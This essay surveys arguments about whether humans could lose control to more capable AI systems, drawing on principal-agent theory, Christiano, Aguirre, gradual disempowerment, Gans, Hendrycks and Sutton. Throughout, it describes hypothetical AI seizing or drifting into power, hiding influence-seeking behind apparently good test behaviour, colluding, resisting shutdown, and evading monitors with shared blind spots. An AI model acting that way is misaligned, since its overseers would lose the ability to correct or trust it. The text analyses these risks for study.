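A more intelligent manager would not increase his employer's losses, because the calculation already assumes that he reasons perfectly. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had suggested that AI systems would pursue targets that are easy to measure, and that some would seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer steer society. Hanson answers that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find that the people who employ them lose only modest amounts. He thinks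 these losses probably grow in proportion to what the agents do, so if people get twice as much from AI systems, they may also lose twice as much to them but will still be better off.

Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse if all the candidates were more capable. The child kings of the Franks are a discouraging precedent, but they don't refute him. He says delegation is harder when, among other things, agents are difficult to replace or can coordinate with each other, and a Frankish mayor of the palace with a hereditary office and an army was very difficult to replace. Hanson claims that greater intelligence does no harm if everything else stays the same, but with AI much else would change.

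One reply to Hanson is that the models leave out the main danger. In the example, the owner knows that the manager can either work hard or not. Suppose that he can also secretly borrow against the company's assets, which would gain him 200 and cost her 300. A bonus of 20 would not stop him, and she would not learn of the risk from the model, because it leaves this option out. The fear about advanced AI is that it will think of options its designers did not. Economists have built a few models in which the principal is unaware of some options, but these assume the unawareness and can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

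The models also usually assume that courts will enforce contracts. This is reasonable for machines about as capable as people, but not for machines that could defy the police. Economists have hardly ever studied a principal who reasons less well than the agent. An agency rent also measures only what the agent gains from the job, and leaves out any harm the agent later uses those gains to do to the principal.

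Hanson regards objections of this kind as generic excuses, since critics can always find some combination of assumptions that nobody has studied. He is right that the theory does not support the idea that intelligence alone makes agents more dangerous. But the theory assumes that the principal can set the terms, withhold payment and rely on the law, and people might lose these abilities. It is therefore reassuring about AI systems that people can still replace, but has little bearing on others. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Christiano was still warning about AI alignment in a lecture in November 2026.

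Other researchers use the theory to find problems rather than to rule them out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's stated objective to a contract, which can almost never cover every situation. People fill the gaps in contracts with custom and common sense, which a machine may not do. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that delegate to each other, where the system giving orders may also be deceived.

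AI systems don't usually receive wages, so their rents would take other forms. Grace gives the example of a system that writes advertisements, which might do everything its employer asked while choosing wording that slightly advanced its own goals. No money would be missing, but the system would have gained some influence.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people need to limit power rather than intelligence. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People have always used technology to increase their own power, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do the same with AI. They think more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI systems, just as factory workers went from heavy labour to minding machines.

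Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that come largely from engineering and computer security. A company can give each system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. None of these requires the supervisor to be more intelligent than the system. A bank clerk who can't open the vault alone is no threat to its contents, however brilliant. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to keep control for commercial reasons, because systems they can't control will make expensive mistakes.

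People with AI tools would also be harder to outclass than people without them. Grace notes that an independent AI artist would work far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of 2022 who used an image generator. She suggests that an independent system might still have an advantage where developers can't build an equivalent tool. It might also gain from knowing the final goal, which lets it make every step serve that goal, and from using its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool. This last advantage matters only for quick decisions. Someone choosing a mortgage has time to find a calculator, but someone defending a computer network from a fast attacker may not. People with tools are therefore likely to compete better with independent systems at planning a budget than at fighting a battle. Grace adds that employers have reason to prefer people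 with tools to an independent system whose motives nobody understands.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also argues that the main danger is an AI system's control over critical infrastructure. In its simulations, compulsory approvals reduced the advantage of intelligent systems and slowed the most intelligent ones disproportionately. To see why, suppose a project takes people 100 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for approval. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast needs one day of thinking but the same 10 days of waiting. It finishes in 11 days instead of 110, so it is only 10 times as fast overall.

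But people might abandon the approvals, because waiting for them takes up 91 per cent of the machine's project, compared with 9 per cent of the human one. A company that skipped them would finish in one day, while a careful competitor would take 11. The more capable the machine, the more its owner gains by removing the restrictions on it. Limiting power may therefore work well technically and still fail, because the people in charge of the limits have strong reasons to relax them.

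### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre thinks such limits would fail against superintelligence even if people wanted to keep them. In his paper *Control Inversion* (2025), he writes that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons for thinking they could not do all this.

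The first argument that people could lose control of a more capable AI system is that they would face a faster and more strategic opponent. This assumes that the system has goals its controllers don't share, so it applies only to misaligned systems. The second argument applies even to a perfectly aligned system, whose thinking would be so much faster, deeper and more complex than a person's that human control would be impossible or meaningless. The third is that competition pushes companies to delegate more to AI and cut back on safeguards, and that systems might spread by themselves.

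Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, and so would experience only about a week in each year of the company's time. Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 435* how weeks of work go by each time the boss goes to sleep. The staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for every answer, so they find ways round the boss and gradually take the decisions themselves. Nobody has to plan a coup for the boss to end up like a later Merovingian king, who signed what the mayor of the palace had already decided.

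The story shows convincingly that slow people can't approve every decision of a fast machine, but not that they can't control it in other ways. Voters can intervene only every few years and could not explain most of the laws their governments pass. They would fail Aguirre's test on understanding and on overriding decisions, yet they have some control because they can choose a different government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also says that people can keep control without manually approving every action, and mentions limited permissions, automatic monitoring and tested emergency procedures.

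Speed is most dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. If a government does badly, voters can usually replace it before the damage is permanent. A machine that does a year's work in a week leaves much less time to notice a problem, and rules written in advance may not cover what it does next. So the second reason is strong for systems with broad permissions in areas such as weapons or finance, and weaker for a system that can only propose designs for people to test. Aguirre himself thinks there might be a route to controlled superintelligence, in which developers build systems they can mathematically prove are safe and increase the systems' abilities gradually, but he says this would require a near-complete reversal of the industry's current priorities.

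### Corporations and constitutions

People already live with organisations that can do far more than any individual. Grace concludes that the usual argument about AI proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, have superhuman abilities, and try to make as much money as possible, which is not the same as doing what is good for humanity. By this reasoning, they would be expected to take control of the future and ruin it. Grace says they do cause real problems, but most people don't regard them as a threat to human existence.

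Grace argues that if corporations don't take over because they are made of people, or because they aren't intelligent or single-minded enough, then the argument about AI has to mention these differences, which it usually doesn't. The most important difference is probably that corporations depend on employees, who can refuse an order, report a crime or resign. No company can do much if most of its employees refuse or resign. A company run entirely by AI systems would lack this restraint unless the systems were willing to refuse too.

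The East India Company is a partial exception to the good record of corporations. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave this British trading company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it went on to conquer much of India with its own army. Indian rulers lost control of the company because they could neither dismiss it nor do without its soldiers. Parliament in London kept control because it could do both. The company depended on a charter that Parliament had to renew, and in 1858 the British state took over the government of India from the company.

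*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on constitutions to propose a way of keeping powerful AI systems under control. (The title is unrelated to Russell's gorilla.) The paper argues that lawmakers are wrong to treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Some systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and direct the flow of information with little human involvement. The paper proposes treating such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. The proposal is based on what the systems do, not on whether they are conscious or deserve rights.

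They divide power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people tell), authoritative and physical. Lawmakers could then ask which kinds an AI system has gained and who can check it. A business might have economic power over a system while a court has authority over both. The aim, as in a federal constitution, is for no actor to hold enough power to ignore the others.

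This describes how societies control capable institutions better than the image of one supervisor watching one machine does. A supreme court with no soldiers of its own can restrain a president who commands an army, but only because officials and soldiers will obey the court if the president defies it. Constitutional checks on AI would likewise depend on who carried out the courts' orders, and they would lose much of their force if AI systems took over that work too. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their proposals presuppose a liberal democracy, where power is already divided.

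### A machine that fears its successor

Japan's shoguns soon lost power to their subordinates, as its emperors had. After Yoritomo died, his wife's family, the Hōjō, became regents and ran the government for a series of powerless shoguns. Anyone who takes power this way may later lose it the same way. The economist Joshua Gans asks whether an AI system would worry about this too.

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips enters this economy with no power. It can use resources to become more powerful, and will do so as long as the extra power brings in more resources than it took to gain. If this holds at every level of power, the AI will become stronger than every human and take everything.

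Gans says that someone who switches on an AI has a control problem if three things are true:

1. The AI wants something different from the person who switches it on.
2. It wants more resources than that person and everyone weaker hold between them.
3. It is, or will become, more powerful than that person.

He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and can become more powerful only by switching on one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI is then in the same position as the humans who made it, because the power specialist would want power, not paperclips, and would soon be strong enough to take its maker's resources. If the paperclip AI has enough metal for a thousand paperclips, it can make a thousand by leaving the specialist off and none by switching it on, so it leaves the specialist off. It will still use research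 specialists, because they have no power to seize anything and would refuse to switch on a power specialist for the same reason. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and has to trade for what it needs, which leaves people no worse off.

The model creates a dilemma for the view that control always passes to the most capable agent. If the view is correct, a machine that builds a more capable successor with different goals will lose control to it. A machine that understood this would have a strong reason not to start the chain of ever better machines that Good predicted. If the view is false, a machine might be able to control a more capable successor, and greater capability alone would not prove that people must lose control of machines.

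Machines may avoid this problem by using methods that people lack. A machine might improve itself while keeping the same goals, and would then have no separate successor that could threaten it. Gans accepts that the danger would return in that case, and says his model can't determine whether such self-improvement is possible. He also considers whether a machine could give a specialist the goal of collecting resources for its maker. He doubts it, because the specialist could never be quite sure it had finished and might go on gathering power to be safe. But a machine might be able to copy its own goals into a successor more easily than people can write theirs down.

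The model also leaves out rivalry. People understand the control problem but are building more capable AI anyway, partly because they expect that others will if they don't. Competing machines might do the same. An AI that starts with enough power to overcome everyone also doesn't need to build a stronger one. The model's reassuring conclusion therefore applies only to machines that start out weak and can't gain power by themselves.

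### Setting AI systems against each other

People might keep control by using several AI systems that check one another. One could inspect another's work, and customers could leave any system that behaved badly. Small parties have often gained from rivalry between larger ones. For example, if two shareholders have 49 votes each and a third has 2, the third has as much voting power as either of the others, because any two of them make a majority. People could similarly have a large say in a world where AI systems did most of the work, if the systems disagreed with each other and obeyed the rules.

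The obvious objection is that the systems might side with one another. Hanson lists coordination between agents as one thing that makes delegation harder, and AI systems may coordinate more easily than people do, especially if they are copies of one model and share the same goals. Gans's jungle model excludes alliances, so we can't use it to judge how likely they are.

Systems can also fail together without conspiring. Suppose each of three AI inspectors has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous action. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies with identical blind spots, they will all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third inspectors add nothing. Using models from different companies should help, but not if those companies trained them with much the same data and methods. Systems with different goals are less likely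 to cooperate against people, though a shared interest in avoiding shutdown might still lead them to do so.

Rivalry between more capable parties does not always help a less capable one, even when the rivals never cooperate. The Frankish kingdoms had separate mayors who fought each other for decades. In 687 one of them defeated his main rival and became the most powerful man in all the kingdoms, but the kings were no better off. Wars between people in eastern Congo have been disastrous for the gorillas there. Voters benefit from competition between political parties because they choose the winner. People would benefit in the same way from competition between AI systems only if the systems still needed something that people could give to one and withhold from another.

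## What handing control to more capable systems would involve

AI systems could gain control by seizure, by delegation from people who chose to give it to them, or by drift, through a long series of small handovers that nobody considered as a whole.

| Route | Who decides | What people still hold | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | The systems | Whatever the systems leave them | Only by defeating the systems or bargaining with them |
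| Delegation | Some people, often on behalf of others | Legal authority and any powers they kept back | Yes, if they kept a way to do it and the systems respect it |
| Drift | Many people, each about one small task | Ownership, votes and titles | Easily at first, later only by acting together |

One route can lead to another, as drift led to seizure for the Frankish kings and their mayors of the palace.

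### How to tell when control has passed

A seizure of control is usually obvious, at least afterwards, but in a gradual drift there is no moment when control clearly passes to machines. Two questions help to show whether people have lost control: whether they could take it back with consequences they would accept, and whether results would still change if their wishes did. People are in control if the answer to both is yes, however much of the work machines do, and have lost it if both answers are no.

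The answers can also differ. A country whose AI systems run the power grid might get whatever it asks for but be unable to manage without them, so its control would last only as long as the systems obeyed. Savers who never look at their automated pension fund are in the opposite position. They could move their money tomorrow, but until they do, a change in what they want has no effect on how the fund is run. They still have control but aren't using it, which is less serious than losing it.

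People can also lose control temporarily and later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people lose their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, which excludes temporary loss of control and dependence on machines alone.

### A firm that stops doing its own buying

Suppose a furniture maker that employs 20 buyers hands its purchasing to an AI system in stages. To apply the test, suppose the owners decide to stop buying from a supplier that sells illegally logged timber.

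At first the system only drafts orders, and a buyer approves each one. The buyers cross out the supplier's name when the owners tell them to, and the firm could drop the system tomorrow. The system then starts approving orders below $1,000 by itself. The owners now have to tell the buyers and also change the system's instructions, but the buyers can still check its work, and taking back the small orders would require only some extra hours.

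Once the system approves every order, the firm keeps just two buyers. The system drops the supplier when the owners tell it to, but it may keep buying the same timber through a middleman, and the two buyers can't check thousands of orders. To take the work back, the firm would have to hire 18 people and wait while they learned which suppliers to trust.

Finally, the system sets the budget for timber, machinery and AI. The directors sign it, but nobody on the staff could have drawn up an alternative. If the system aims at profit and illegal timber is cheap, the owners' objection may make little difference to what the firm buys.

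Chin and colleagues point out that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Until the last stage, the owners give up decisions about particular orders but still set the goals those orders serve. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control, and the owners risk losing that ability when they hand over the budget.

Whether the firm can afford to go back to human buyers depends on whether its competitors go back too. Suppose it has annual sales of $100 million and costs of $97 million, and human buyers would add $4 million to its costs. If it alone went back, it would lose $1 million a year. If all its competitors did the same, they could all raise their prices and survive. So each firm may have lost control of its purchasing even though the firms together, or a government, could still recover it.

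The firm could reach the last stage by delegation, drift or seizure. It would be delegation if the directors approved the whole plan at the start, drift if they approved each step because the previous one had gone well, and seizure if the system locked the buyers out when they tried to take the work back.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how drift could end badly even if no machine sought power. A goal is easier to pursue if you can measure success quickly, because you can try many methods and keep the ones that work. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing her would help to create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning works largely by this kind of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to make people much better at pursuing goals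 that are easy to measure than goals that aren't.

People would therefore give machines measurable targets that stand in for what they care about, and over time, meeting those targets would do less to achieve what people want. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime might at first prevent crimes but later suppress complaints. People can currently catch this by comparing police records with surveys of whether people have been victims of crime. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, until they become too complicated for people to make. People would then hand that job to machines too, again with measurable targets. Investors would still own companies and try to do some good with the profits, but their advisers might convince them that they were succeeding when they were not.

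Language models already help people think through questions whose answers can't easily be scored, so the gap may be narrower than Christiano feared in 2019. But developers train these models partly on users' ratings, and users sometimes like answers that don't help them.

The second half of the essay describes how a gradual loss of control could turn into AI systems seizing it. Training searches through many possible systems for ones that perform well. A system that sought influence would also perform well, to get people to rely on it. Testing for good behaviour might only teach such a system to look well behaved. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems like this. He is somewhat reassured that developers improve systems gradually, because a system might be doing roughly what they want before it is sophisticated enough to pretend.

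If many institutions came to depend on influence-seeking systems, a war or a large cyberattack could make the systems fail together. The systems would then gain more by securing their own position than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared mass delegation to taking on 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to replace them. By then, people would be unable to take back control, even if nobody had yet tried.

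### Why firms and armies might not stop

Most people would presumably want to stop before handing over control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition would keep them from stopping. In his example, a company checks its AI system's work carefully at first, then drops the checks after months without a mistake. It replaces detailed instructions with broad ones, such as planning a new marketing campaign, and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire people to carry out its plans. Companies that refuse to give their systems this much freedom lose business to their competitors that do.

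Competition would also affect which systems survive. Hendrycks applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can easily meet all three. A system instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one instructed "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Careful developers might not be able to prevent this. If 1 per cent of systems had the weaker rule and their number doubled every year relative to the rest, they would be a majority within seven years.

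However, Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits spread. Dogs meet them too, but people chose which dogs to breed, and over thousands of years this made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are. Customers and regulators could likewise favour honest AI systems if they could recognise them. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where they can't tell the difference, since a system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. He accepts that enough economic and international coordination could stop the process.

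Competition can shift values before any AI system works alone. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants subtly change what those teams produce, and the teams win because they are faster, more and more important work will reflect values that the teams' human members might not endorse.

### When institutions no longer need people

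Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work and cooperation. They consider this dependence more important than deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

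A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour about 60 per cent. If machines did the work, people would no longer earn the money that makes businesses care what they want.

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines for its police and army could ignore a tax strike or a mutiny.

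Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that destroys the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, an ideology could survive even if it ruined every human community that believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce each other. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against any limits on it. People as a whole could lose influence even if every system did just what its owner asked.

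People could lose control and still live comfortably. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy.

The best real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so need little from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens. But those citizens have little say in how they are governed, so the two countries fit relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Norway is also rich in oil but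 has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. The paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still need their citizens, is therefore sensible, though the paper exaggerates the danger.

### Owners, voters and kings

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems receive no wages, their owners collect all the income, and superhuman advisers can invest it for them. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Officials and company heads would keep their legal powers and could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control. The post predicts that power will become concentrated in a few human hands and describes this as a serious danger. It estimates that all humans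 losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disputes the claim about ownership. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they were ideally placed to finance factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in some countries peacefully, because most of the growth came from new kinds of business that they didn't own. Investors today have a similar problem, because an index fund covers established companies but misses most start-ups. Independent AI agents could also keep and invest part of the value they created, since owners could never predict exactly how much they could charge.

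Readers of the post raised two good objections. First, the heirs of the nobility are still rich on average, so a class can lose its dominance without its members losing much. Second, the aristocrats had to rely on industrialists and workers who had their own interests. If the aristocrats had owned half the capital and half the country's industrialists had worked faithfully for them, they would probably have kept their share. Ownership therefore protects people much better if AI systems are loyal to their owners, and it protects only those who own something.

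Kulveit's reply to the first post discussed legal power using the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much they collect or what happens to it. Another reader answered that British kings didn't lose their power by drift. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Later kings gave way peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. The example therefore shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is weak evidence that power can be lost without anyone using or threatening force.

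Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom "aligned" systems would obey. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution. Ministers might then approve decisions that no particular person could change. If the systems obeyed a president personally, the president would become a dictator, and officials and citizens would resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the people in charge would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. They probably would if a few dozen people could agree on what to do, but they are less likely to if each fears that a rival will gain from any delay.

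Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to another but not how losses provoke public resistance. People form movements, governments change course, and fear of a technology can transform a society before the technology arrives. He doubts that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken opposition, and Christiano expects any country that stops to fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline unlikely. But the timing of resistance matters as much as its strength, because it is most effective while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

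### How much people have delegated so far

Most delegation to AI in ordinary workplaces is still at an early stage. For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common tasks. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7 per cent of respondents.

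More often, AI does only part of a task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57 per cent used AI for that work, but only 10 per cent said it did most or all of it. For every other task, the share who said AI did most or all of the work was below 7 per cent. Workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs with minor edits at most, and 6 per cent without any. About one in six tasks took longer with AI than without it.

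In the furniture maker example, most of these workers would be letting AI draft orders, and a few would be letting it approve them. The light editing may mean that the drafts were good or that nobody looked at them closely, and Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. The survey also didn't ask whether workers could still do the task themselves, which would help show whether they could take it back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. These figures would come closer to measuring a transfer of control.

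This survey is too small to describe the few Americans who work at AI companies, where delegation has probably gone further than anywhere else. Delegation also matters more there because, as Hendrycks notes, people will have less influence over future AI systems if current ones develop them.

### Would a transfer have to be bad?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over control could itself be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI systems might be neither. This is a good argument for letting AI systems make many decisions, but a weaker one for giving up the ability to overrule them, since people would need that ability most if the systems turned out not to be aligned.

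Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes trust handoffs from decision handoffs in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). In a trust handoff, people give AI systems the chance to betray them and rely on the systems not to. In a decision handoff, the systems make the decisions. A government that let AI systems automate its AI research and join its military might have handed over trust while its ministers still made all the decisions. Someone could also be sure that an AI system would never lie and still not want it to decide everything.

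Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a limited handover. AI systems would deal with urgent dangers from powerful AI, while people kept their options open and decided long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. The post *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that the systems might later hand decisions back, for instance if they found they could not make more capable versions of themselves trustworthy, so it advises people not to dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

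Other writers want the systems to do more than carry out present wishes. An essay from the research group Forethought argues that if people hand over control, they should give it to systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. Otherwise the systems might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. Systems that reason about ethics in this way might do far more good than obedient ones. But people would have lost control under the second half of the test, because results would follow the systems' judgement rather than human wishes.

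Stuart Russell worries that even obedient machines could harm people by making them helpless, a process he calls enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years passing on what they know, because civilisation would have ended if they had stopped. If machines could keep civilisation running, people would have less reason to learn how to do it themselves. Russell thinks the remedy is a culture that values being capable, since no change to the machines would be enough. Enfeeblement would also make delegation harder to reverse, because lost skills are hard to recover, as the Polar Inuit found with the kayak.

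### Machines as successors

Some people would accept a permanent transfer of control. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that succession by AI or by technologically enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, agreed, though his later essay on intelligence and power casts doubt on the last step. Sutton didn't defend that step, and the evidence on politicians and chief executives only partially supports it.

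Sutton said people can choose to regard intelligent machines as their offspring and be proud of them. He also thinks people shouldn't feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly compared humanity to ageing parents whose children go on without them in *Mind Children* (1988). Robin Hanson argues that human descendants would also develop values we would find strange, so it is inconsistent to fear this only when the descendants are machines.

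Patel objected that kinship is little reason to trust a successor with power. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Hanson's comparison also leaves out speed. Parents usually have decades to influence their children and see how they turn out, whereas a company might replace one AI system with a very different one within months.

Sutton wants any change to be voluntary. Seizure clearly would not be. Drift would not be either, though this is less obvious because people agree to each step but never to the overall change. Delegation could be voluntary, but if a few company directors or ministers made the decision, most people would not have agreed to it.

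*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a gentler outcome, in which humans keep their wealth and share power with AI systems to the benefit of both. One reader of the post on capital ownership similarly compared people today to aristocrats, many of whom gained personally from the changes that ended their class's dominance. Another reader jokingly asked whether someone so relaxed about losing power would also hand over all their possessions. The objection is serious, because the change looks harmless only if the new holders of power care about those who lost it.

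Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is about how agents with different values should treat one another. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. He argues that this mistrust can lead people to want extreme control over the universe, which is also what they fear machines will want. People who treat every agent with different values as a threat have little basis for objecting when a machine reasons the same way about them. According to *AGI Farm*, a reader's account of the essays, Carlsmith prefers gentleness and liberalism but still thinks some firmness about control is important. Someone with this view could refuse to let AI systems command an army and still not demand that humans decide everything forever.

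## What human-level AI means and how it differs from a person

Writers disagree about which AI systems would count as human-level. Aguirre complains that the phrase doesn't specify which humans a system has to match, or in which abilities.

### Four standards and one website

The lowest standard for human-level AI is the ability of an average person. An average person can't remove an appendix or audit a bank, so a system could meet this standard and still be unable to do most skilled jobs.

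A higher standard is to match experts in each field. Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a version limited to intellectual tasks that people do on a computer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He admits that this leaves out most jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world. No human meets even this narrower standard, because nobody is an expert in law, chemistry and music at once.

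Other writers ask whether a system could do any job that a person can do remotely. Such jobs take more than expert knowledge, because a remote worker has to find out what a client wants, keep a project going for weeks and notice when something has gone wrong. Surveys of AI researchers have also included cost, with questions about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that used $10,000 of computing to do a clerk's daily work would match the clerk's ability but be too expensive for employers to use.

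The same system can pass some of these tests and fail others. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, to recreate the course and make it fun. It built a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems with Auden's published remarks. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 did not catch any of these problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes after Mollick complained.

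An average person could not have built the site, and it was surely cheaper than months of human work. As research, it is comparable to an expert's work. But a good freelance designer would have noticed that the first version was dull before sending it to the client. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

### Great mathematics and cluttered charts

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The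 same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics.

That model still fails at most freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real projects from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well. The later scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

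| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best system at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A system can be very good at the individual steps of a project and still score low on whole projects. Suppose a project has ten steps, and one bad step ruins it. If the steps are independent, a system that gets each one right 84 per cent of the time will complete about 17 per cent of projects. At about 92 per cent per step, it would complete about 43 per cent. So a moderate improvement at each step could produce a jump like the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

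A system can also save money while failing most of the time. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project. At Anthropic's prices, Fable 5.2 could read a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and write 300,000 more for $20. If a client tries the system first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, which is 58.7 per cent of the time, the client pays the freelancer about $294 per project on average. The client saves money if checking the system's work costs less than about $186. Someone who judges by cost might therefore call the system human-level years before someone who judges by whole jobs.

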